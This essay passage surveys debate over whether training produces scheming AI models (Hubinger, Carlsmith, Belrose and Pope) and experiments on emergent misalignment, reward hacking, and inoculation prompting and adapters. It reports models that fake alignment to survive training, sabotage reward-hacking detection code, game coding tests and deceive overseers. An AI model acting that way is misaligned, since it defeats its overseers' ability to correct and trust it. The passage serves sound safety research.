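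Hubinger compares the three kinds of model under this assumption by asking how many changes SGD would have to make to reach each one, and how much each change would immediately improve performance. He starts every path from a model with rough proxies, which are goals, such as running to the right, that usually lead to the correct behaviour.

SGD produces an internally aligned model only if it perfects the model's proxies before the model understands its own training. Scheming would then bring no improvement, so the model would stay aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because correcting a proxy that is already nearly right improves the score very little, while learning more about the world keeps helping. He notes that developers use far more computation on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning. The exception is a very simple objective.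 Predicting text may be simple enough for SGD to get the goal right early, so he guessed that pretraining alone would not produce schemers.

On the path to corrigible alignment, the model comes to understand its training while its proxies are still poor. Its knowledge of the world then describes what the developers want better than the proxies that drive its actions do, so SGD can raise the score by connecting its actions to that description. The right connection is hard to make because "whatever this computer stores", "whatever the person in that chair says" and "whatever the head of the company says" will usually give the same instructions, and SGD has to correct the connection each time they differ. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother.

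The path to scheming begins in the same way, but SGD leaves the proxy in place and extends it into the future, so that an agent that wanted to collect coins in this episode now wants to collect them for ever. If the model understands its training, it can work out that the best way to get coins later is to do what the developers want now. Everything it knows about the developers' wishes then improves its score at once, without SGD having to specify those wishes. From then on, the model scores equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so nothing in training except regularisation would correct that goal.

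Nobody has measured the length of any of these paths. Extending the goal's time horizon improves the score only if the model already understands its training, plans far enough ahead, and concludes that good behaviour now will protect the goal later. Without that conclusion, a somewhat longer horizon might make the score worse. The path to corrigible alignment may also be shorter than Hubinger suggests, because a pretrained language model already represents what people usually mean by an instruction. He considered only the most plausible path to each kind of model, and acknowledged that a proper analysis would add up the probabilities of all the paths to it.

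### If every run ends in the same place

If path dependence is low, similar training runs reach much the same solution whatever happens early on. As evidence, Hubinger cited grokking, in which the early failures don't seem to affect the final algorithm, and the close match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. He leaned slightly towards this view, but said the truth could lie between high and low path dependence or combine features of both, with all runs ending alike and researchers able to predict that ending from early training.

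Under this assumption, only the properties of the finished model matter, and Hubinger compares the candidates by simplicity and speed. A model is simpler if its parameters need less information to specify its algorithm. As a first pass at simplicity, he counts how many versions of each candidate there are. There is only one Jesus, since he must have exactly God's values. There are several Luthers, because several equivalent Bibles would do. There are a great many Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it long-term.

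He then compares the three kinds of model by dividing each into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and an objective. All three need roughly the same knowledge and planning procedure, so they differ mainly in the objective. An internally aligned model must contain the developers' whole objective, however complicated. A corrigibly aligned model needs a correct way of pointing to that objective. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, which stays just as simple when the developers' objective becomes more complicated.

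Some invented numbers show how sensitive the result is. Suppose that the pointer takes 50 bits to specify, the simplest long-term goal takes 40, and each additional bit halves a model's probability. Scheming is then favoured over corrigible alignment by about 1,000 to one. But if the parameters need another 20 bits to connect the long-term goal to good behaviour in training, corrigible alignment is favoured by about 1,000 to one. Hubinger assumes that the planning procedure makes this connection without extra bits, which may be right but depends on how real networks store their reasoning.

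Speed means how much computation the model needs when it runs. A preference for speed counts against a schemer, because it has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should pursue someone else's for now. An aligned model can skip that step. Hubinger saw only a little hope in this, since developers build bigger models because extra computation makes them better. He also argued from the peak in double descent that a strong preference for small, fast models would select the networks that generalise worst. This second argument is weaker than he made it sound, because the peak depends heavily on the training conditions and a network's width is an imperfect measure of the computation an algorithm needs.

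Hubinger concluded that training would probably favour schemers under both assumptions, though he couldn't say how strongly. He described developers as being some number of bits "underwater". At 10 bits, a modest change to training might be enough to favour an aligned model, but 10,000 bits might mean redesigning the whole process. He said that researchers don't understand these biases very well, and that he had chosen simplicity and speed because he knew how to analyse them, although other biases certainly exist. He expected real models to be messy rather than clean examples of any one kind.

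The two analyses reach the same answer under opposite assumptions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no other assumptions in common. Both suppose that the model has a distinct goal and that a long-term goal is easy to acquire. An error in either shared assumption would affect both analyses.

### More schemers than saints

Hubinger's count of Jesuses, Luthers and Pascals is a counting argument, meaning an argument that training will probably produce a certain kind of model because more of the possible models are of that kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, discussed two versions in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. According to the strict version, models that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while schemers can earn it with a very wide range of goals. More of the high-scoring models are therefore schemers, and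 other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one. Carlsmith preferred a hazy version, according to which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid them. He admitted that this was "not especially principled".

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by constructing a parallel argument with an obviously false conclusion. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can do anything on new data. More of the possible networks memorise, so by this argument SGD should nearly always produce one that fails on new data. People once reasoned this way, and expected any model with more parameters than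 data points to overfit, or learn its training data too closely to be useful elsewhere.

They illustrated the parody with a real network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems, and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that assign one of those sums to every problem is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

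The network trained on 992 problems, and $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions, or about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$, answer all of them correctly. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these functions that also get more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for standard software to compute. Calculating it with logarithms gives roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Networks do learn addition from examples, which we would never see if SGD picked one of these functions at random.

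The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more of the bad functions. With suitable training settings, though, wider networks usually generalise better. Networks can represent the bad functions, as the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues did, so an inability to represent them can't explain why the parody fails.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair. Elsewhere, the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. It would be wrong to treat every angle at which a tumbling die could come to rest as equally likely, because a die almost never balances on a corner. And if we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle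 gives every event a probability of one half.

### What should one count?

Hubinger replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things, because a counting argument should run over programs or parameter settings, never over functions. He illustrated this with an exercise in which someone fits a model to points on a straight line and reasons that there is only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorise the points, so memorising is more likely. The mistake is the claim that there is only one way to learn the line, since a great many programs compute it, including the shortest one with any amount of useless code added.

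The addition example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a network is a file of a million bits, each set at random, and a program for addition takes 1,000 of them (both figures are invented). Each stored answer takes about 14.3 bits, so a table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits. The rest of the file can contain anything in either case, so files that contain the addition program outnumber files that contain the table by more than $10^{3{,}900}$ to one. The memorising files still compute far more *different* functions, which is what Belrose and Pope counted, but far fewer files compute each of those functions.

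Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. In terms of counting, the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than the list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" takes less space than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next can fill in the rest. A shorter specification leaves more bits free, so both counting and simplicity favour it. A proper count thus predicts that networks will generalise, and Byrnes thought it could still predict that they will scheme.

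This answers the parody as an objection to all counting arguments, but it does much less to support the particular count that Hubinger needs. One commenter pointed out that Hubinger spoke of a single saint in his talk, which makes no sense if he was counting parameter settings, since enormous numbers of them would produce the same saint. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level explanation and that he had never believed in counting functions. Belrose answered that, in that case, the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than saints is substantive and empirical, and could easily be false.

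Belrose also objected to using programs as a substitute for networks. SGD adjusts the parameters of a calculation whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths, so she thought that measures based on the shortest program or the smallest circuit did not apply. She suggested using Gaussian processes, the approximation to very wide networks that Mingard and colleagues relied on. Hubinger welcomed this as exactly the sort of count he likes, but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a high-level property like deception. Belrose had not seen anyone make the connection and Hubinger did not point her to an example, so neither knew how to do the count that would settle their dispute.

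### Reasoning from ignorance

Carlsmith defended the hazy argument differently, in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He meant it for people who don't know which goals SGD favours. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else about Bob, Carlsmith would give a "hefty" probability to Chinese food. Suppose he then learns that Bob played golf last week, though the same town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting the options would have wrongly favoured the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't see why this should change his estimate about the restaurant very much. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had the evidence, and that being wrong about overfitting doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

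He conceded that the failure to overfit might be more specific evidence if it showed that SGD prefers models with some property that schemers lack. Someone would still have to identify that property. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers may be simple. Consistency between training and deployment doesn't rule out schemers either, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

The restaurant example also shows a weakness in the hazy argument, because the answer depends on what we count. Counting restaurants gives Chinese food a probability of about 91%, while counting cuisines gives it 33%. Carlsmith acknowledged in a footnote that "hefty" can be the wrong answer for some ways of dividing up the possibilities. Counting restaurants seems more sensible than counting cuisines because we know roughly how people choose where to eat. We have no comparable knowledge of how SGD selects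 among goals, and the hazy argument is meant to work without it.

A forum discussion in May 2026 returned to this problem through Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post that began the discussion argued that the same is true of a "random" goal, and that people who argue about AI often disagree because they have chosen different spaces to count in without saying so.

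One commenter replied that goals compatible with human survival would be a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals, unless somebody built in a preference for them. He asked readers to imagine every possible setting of the parameters in a transformer with a quadrillion layers, and argued that hardly any of the settings that gave a superintelligence would give a friendly one. The post's author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but compared it to counting possible strings of DNA. Hardly any of the strings that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution easily produced clever animals with legs.

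The commenter implicitly conceded the same point with his own figures, which he described as the first numbers that came to mind. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in $10^{9{,}999}$. He raised it to roughly 20% after allowing for pretraining, and to perhaps 50% after allowing for later training. Although he firmly believes in counting arguments, the count contributes almost nothing to his final estimate, which depends on what he believes about training. The post's author eventually granted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train the systems.

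### The coin that moved

Zack Davis, another commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope, pointed out that when researchers placed the coin in CoinRun at random in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules would also have matched those few episodes, and SGD learned none of them. Davis took this as evidence against the general claim that, because there are so many ways to do well in training, you don't get what you train for.

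A critic answered that, under any reasonable account of what networks favour, unwanted ways of generalising would still far outweigh the wanted ones. Davis asked why this had not prevented deep learning's successes. For example, assistants trained mostly on English instructions also follow instructions in other languages.

Byrnes thought that CoinRun was the wrong test because the agent in the game is nowhere near capable of scheming. For a model that is capable of it, *every* goal fits all the training data. A model that wanted to make things as black as possible would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it, if it understood that doing so would let it survive training and pursue blackness later. Moving the coin can therefore rule out the goal "run to the right" but not scheming. Byrnes added that if powerful AI can plan and deceive, training has already overcome whatever made those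 abilities unlikely, so the need for them no longer counts against scheming. He agreed that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out scheming, and he was unsure that they were a good way to think about current language models.

Davis initially rated the essay +9 in the forum's review. He cut the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes, explaining that he had been assuming networks favour fast algorithms more than short ones.

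Byrnes is right that CoinRun provides little direct evidence about capable schemers, but it is relevant to Hubinger's account of how a model becomes one. Hubinger argues that internal alignment is unlikely because SGD would take too long to perfect the proxies. In CoinRun, a small change to the data corrected the proxy long before the agent could have understood its own training. However, Hubinger limited his claim to complicated objectives, and collecting a coin is a simple one. It would be more informative to know how quickly the amount of corrective data needed grows as objectives become more complicated.

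### Does the model have a goal to count?

Part of the dispute would remain even if researchers understood SGD's biases perfectly, because it concerns what a goal is. Belrose and Pope considered defending counting arguments with a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who restricts the principle of indifference to whatever is fundamental in an explanation. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. That would make it legitimate to count schemers but not overfitting networks.

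Belrose and Pope reject the premise, which they call goal realism. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a label people give to the pattern. They doubt that SGD would produce a separate goal slot attached to an all-purpose planner, because such a planner would have to keep information relevant to every possible goal and could not specialise in its actual task.

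They also argue that a model with an explicit internal objective need not pursue that objective in any general sense. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it would find odd ones that happen to fool the scorer, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. This is a good warning against assuming that a model will pursue any internal score as a general goal. But the system only picks from a list, and a model that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions might behave quite differently.

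Carlsmith objected that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and sees that the ticket will get him there. If models become as strategic as people are, he thinks their goals will be real enough for scheming to make sense. He had also limited his report to models that pursue goals and are trained on varied, long tasks, so he wasn't claiming that all training produces such models. In a later exchange, one of the essay's authors narrowed the disagreement considerably by saying that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

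Their last argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who claimed that natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to look for a precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, because evolution and SGD only have to produce good behaviour in the situations that are likely to arise. This is reassuring only if the situations after deployment are like those in training. If they are not, the two frogs behave differently. For example, the frog that aims at black dots will snap at a small black pellet and the other will not, whether we call that a difference in goals or in habits.

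The arguments over functions and parameter settings, and over how much short descriptions and fast algorithms matter, are about biases, and experiments could in principle settle them. Hubinger's comparison of objectives and Byrnes's strings also require a part of the model that holds its goal and has its own complexity. Without such a part, it is meaningless to say that one goal takes 40 bits and another 50, however well we understand SGD. The disagreement about restaurants and chords is separate, since it concerns what to believe in the absence of evidence.

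### Biases that might work against scheming

Belrose and Pope did offer some evidence about biases. They wrote that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, and that shallow networks would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. They also thought that the bias towards low frequencies counts against a schemer, which has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue that it could succeed. They concluded that scheming should have a very low probability of arising spontaneously in future systems, "perhaps 0.1% or less".

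Neither bias is strong enough evidence for a probability as low as 0.1%. Reasoning models, which are now common, can chain many steps together even if each step is shallow. Ordinary competence also requires abrupt changes in behavior. For example, adding "not" to an instruction should reverse what a model does, and language models learn this well enough. A bias toward low frequencies may therefore slow the learning of a sharp switch without preventing it. Moving from even odds to 0.1% requires evidence about 1,000 times as likely if training does not produce schemers as if it does. Belrose and Pope offer two short remarks about general tendencies, which are far weaker evidence than that, and leave the details to a later essay.

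The argument from speed is probably better, though people who accept it disagree about how strong it is. Carlsmith thinks the extra thinking that scheming involves matters more than the simpler goals it allows. Byrnes counts the argument as real evidence against scheming but suspects the effect may be infinitesimal. Hubinger considered rewarding a model for keeping its reasoning short on each question, and guessed that it would then scheme only on questions hard enough to need long reasoning anyway. Researchers could measure how much computation a few additional steps take compared with all the other computation a large model does.

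Carlsmith also objected that Belrose and Pope had not surveyed all the main arguments for scheming. The counting and simplicity arguments ignore the path that SGD takes, but other arguments consider it. In one, training gives a model a long-term goal for ordinary reasons, and the model starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In another, SGD has to turn a flawed model into a high-scoring one, and a schemer's goal happens to be the closest one that would achieve this. Even a complete refutation of the counting argument would not refute these two. They depend on training being path dependent, and the evidence Hubinger had on that in 2022 was mixed.

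Several participants narrowed their claims during the debate. Hubinger repeated that scheming is unlikely in models that have only been through pretraining, and said he worried mainly about the training that comes afterwards. One of his critics conceded that aggressive training on outcomes may well produce models that persistently plan towards goals, and mainly objected to arguments that treat such training and pretraining alike. On both views, the answer depends on the kind of training, which a general preference for simplicity does not take into account. By then, Hubinger had become more hopeful about resolving the question through experiments than through theory, and was working on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Carlsmith also considers empirical work the most promising source of evidence.

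## What have experiments on large language models shown?

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments of the kind that Hubinger and Carlsmith hoped would settle more than theory could. Few test for scheming directly. Usually, researchers train a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, and then test what else has changed. The training examples fit both a model that misbehaves only in that way and one that misbehaves generally, so the tests show which kind the training tends to produce.

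### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

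They also ran two controls, and the models stayed aligned in both. One group was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was fine-tuned on the same insecure answers, but the user's message gave an innocent reason for wanting them, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant slipped a flaw into code for someone who hadn't asked for one.

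Before announcing the result, Betley's group showed other researchers a list of possible outcomes, without saying which had occurred, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual outcomes as highly surprising.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues found almost none in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code. The effect therefore doesn't require a large model, though size may strengthen it.

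In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on wrong answers in many subjects other than code also makes a model broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

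One explanation, given in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning on bad examples erodes a model's safety training. However, Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so erosion can't fully explain the effect.

They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. They reasoned that if so little information can make a model broadly misaligned, general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in their tests.

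### Why training prefers the broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data either by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. Turner, Soligo, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared these two outcomes in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025).

To produce the narrow version, they first had to add a penalty to the loss that grew as the model's answers to non-medical questions moved away from the original model's. With this penalty, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to give bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. So the network can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

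The researchers then measured what made the broad solution easier to learn. One measure was efficiency, or how much the loss falls for a given amount of change to the parameters. When they scaled both solutions to the same size, the broad one had the lower loss. The narrow solution therefore needs a larger change to the parameters to fit the medical examples equally well, and gradient descent reaches nearby solutions first.

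They also measured the stability of each solution. When they added random noise, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution, much as it would in the narrow basins that Huang and colleagues described. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment. A later version of the work found that the broad solution affects the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that the broad solution uses distinctions that were already useful for the model's predictions.

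These measures partly explain the preference, although the researchers chose them after they knew the result. The comparison is also weakened because the narrow solution came from training with a penalty, and a better one might exist that this method did not find. It is unclear whether the gap between the two solutions widens as models grow.

Changing how SGD runs does not seem to remove the preference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules for varying the step size during training, on one model and one subject. None improved general behaviour while fitting the training data at least as well.

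The solutions that models reach from different kinds of bad advice also have a lot in common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, which gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on questions outside those subjects. The study also used 50 pairs of answers based on the medical model's output, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Fine-tuning had raised the relative probability of the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs for the medical and financial models and in 49 for the sporting model. The medical model's score means little because the pairs were chosen from its own answers, but this problem doesn't apply to the other two models.

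### Reward hacking in real training

Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than fine-tuning on insecure code, which nobody would deliberately do to a commercial assistant. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit with a success code before any tests run.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic continued a model's pretraining on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones they knew to be open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour rose sharply.

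The model began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem.

In some runs, the researchers added a line to the training prompts telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model cheated as before, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The misalignment also fell with a milder line, which told the model only that the request was unusual and that its task this time was just to make the grading script pass. In both cases the model learned to cheat, so learning to cheat was not enough to cause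 the broader misalignment. As with the insecure code, the misalignment depended on whether the behaviour went against the user's apparent wishes.

OpenAI's results were milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, although the model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. The two companies used different models, tasks and tests, and we can't tell which difference matters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, complain that Anthropic's report gives too few details about its model and training for others to reproduce the work. Anthropic's report also doesn't show how the effect changes with model size.

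This result was less surprising than the insecure code result. Researchers already knew about emergent misalignment, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had set out to see whether it could arise in realistic training.

### Inoculation prompting

The added line is an example of inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced at about the same time as a separate group. It is a way to teach a model one thing from a set of examples without teaching it another. The developer goes through these steps:

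1. Identify the unwanted trait in the training examples.
2. Add a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for that trait.
3. Fine-tune the model on the examples with this prompt in place.
4. Remove the prompt when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first trained models on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained in the normal way learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still answered in English, a combination that appeared in none of the training examples. The result was similar for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the same prompt, which gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when asked to be concise, but only 35% of the time otherwise.

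Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the examples are less surprising. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If an English-speaking model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the increase is proportional to 0.99. If the prompt raises that probability to 0.98, the increase is proportional to 0.02, about fifty times less. The prompt doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

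The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples, and training on each set then produced much less misalignment. The first set contained insecure code, the second contained reward hacking, and the third expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the added prompt, even the third set had made models somewhat misaligned.

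A prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented the misalignment, but a nearly identical placebo prompt, saying only that users often ask for code, did not. This counts against the idea that any extra text would have helped by making the training examples look unusual.

Another experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers taught the small Qwen model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and Bob still spoke Spanish. When they skipped the first stage and used the same prompt, Bob spoke German. As the explanation predicts, the prompt worked only when the model had already learned to expect German from Alice. In a similar test with capital letters, though, the Alice prompt had a much weaker effect.

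#### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculated models retain some of the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that certain system prompts, even one telling the model to write secure code, could make the models trained on insecure code misaligned again, and they do not know why.

The researchers also retested the control models, which had seemed well behaved after training on conversations where users gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code. Given the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none. The innocent reason therefore probably worked as an accidental inoculation, keeping the misalignment out of ordinary conversations but not entirely preventing the model from learning it.

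The main results came from GPT-4.1. Emergent misalignment was weaker in GPT-4.1-mini and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and inoculation reduced it in both. Tan and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on written examples, so the evidence that inoculation works in reinforcement learning comes from other groups, including MacDiarmid's.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can only inoculate a model against something the prompt can make it do. If safety training has taught a model to refuse to write hate speech, asking for hate speech will not make it less surprising. Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can attach to a model and remove again. They proceed in three steps:

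1. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, taken from a different source than the main training data.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the main data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In one test, researchers wanted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The main data were reckless recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers trained the first adapter on general conversations rewritten to be flagrantly misaligned. With it attached, the model already behaved badly, so there was less bad behaviour left for the second adapter to learn, and it mostly learned French. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt, and used about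 as much French.

Riché and colleagues used pairs of traits that would both otherwise spread to new situations, so a method had to stop one from spreading without stopping the other. This is a better test than many earlier ones. If a researcher only checks that a model has not become generally misaligned, any method that stops it from generalising will look good, including one that stops it from learning at all.

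The adapters did best in tests where inoculation prompts fail. In one of these tests, the model had to learn French from text in a cipher that it could not yet write on request. After training with the adapters, it could speak French and did not reliably use the cipher. The inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. The simplest kind of adapter also left far fewer unexpected triggers for the unwanted trait than inoculation prompts did. After training with an inoculation prompt, later prompts that shared a few words with it, or even contradicted it, could bring the trait back.

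Across nine tests and five families of models, the adapters gave the best combinations of learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. Riché and colleagues do not claim to know how large the improvement is, because the uncertainty is wide. Versions of the adapter that kept more of the wanted trait generally also let through more of the unwanted one and left more triggers. The models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the tests differed between models, so the results do not isolate the effect of size.

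### The persona selection model

These results suggest that a fine-tuned model draws on an idea of what sort of character would give the answers in its training examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, develops this into the general hypothesis that a model in pretraining has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and characters to predict text well. On this view, later training picks out and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

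One hypothesis is that pretraining biases a model towards characters it has already learned. A version of this hypothesis treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the odds begin at 999 to 1 in favour of a helpful assistant over a malicious one, and that the malicious one is 50 times as likely to insert a flaw into a user's code without being asked. After one example of this, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the helpful assistant. After two, they are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. This would explain why inoculation prompting works.

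Taken literally, the Bayesian hypothesis also predicts a larger change in behavior than was observed. After 6,000 examples, the odds would overwhelmingly favor a malicious character, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered most questions normally. It could have learned an erratic character, or one that hides its malice, but allowing for these possibilities makes the hypothesis harder to test. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong.

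#### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues had already found signs of such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of these, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

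In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported similar findings in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

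The features also seem to form during pretraining, before the model is trained to play the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining could still strengthen those traits in the finished assistant. This is good evidence that later training reuses what pretraining built, at least for the traits studied. Marks and colleagues caution, however, that features from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would mostly find the old features even if new ones were common.

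Some evidence comes from behaviour alone. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a statement that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Anthropic's training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but making paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

#### Rival accounts

The main question for safety is whether anything other than the Assistant is pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent, often drawn as a monster called a shoggoth, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters to get some result. For example, if training rewarded a system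 for keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted that.

Some observations count against the shoggoth hypothesis, which holds that an agent with its own aims lies behind the assistant persona. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a model that had only been pretrained would, and showed no sign of such an agent.

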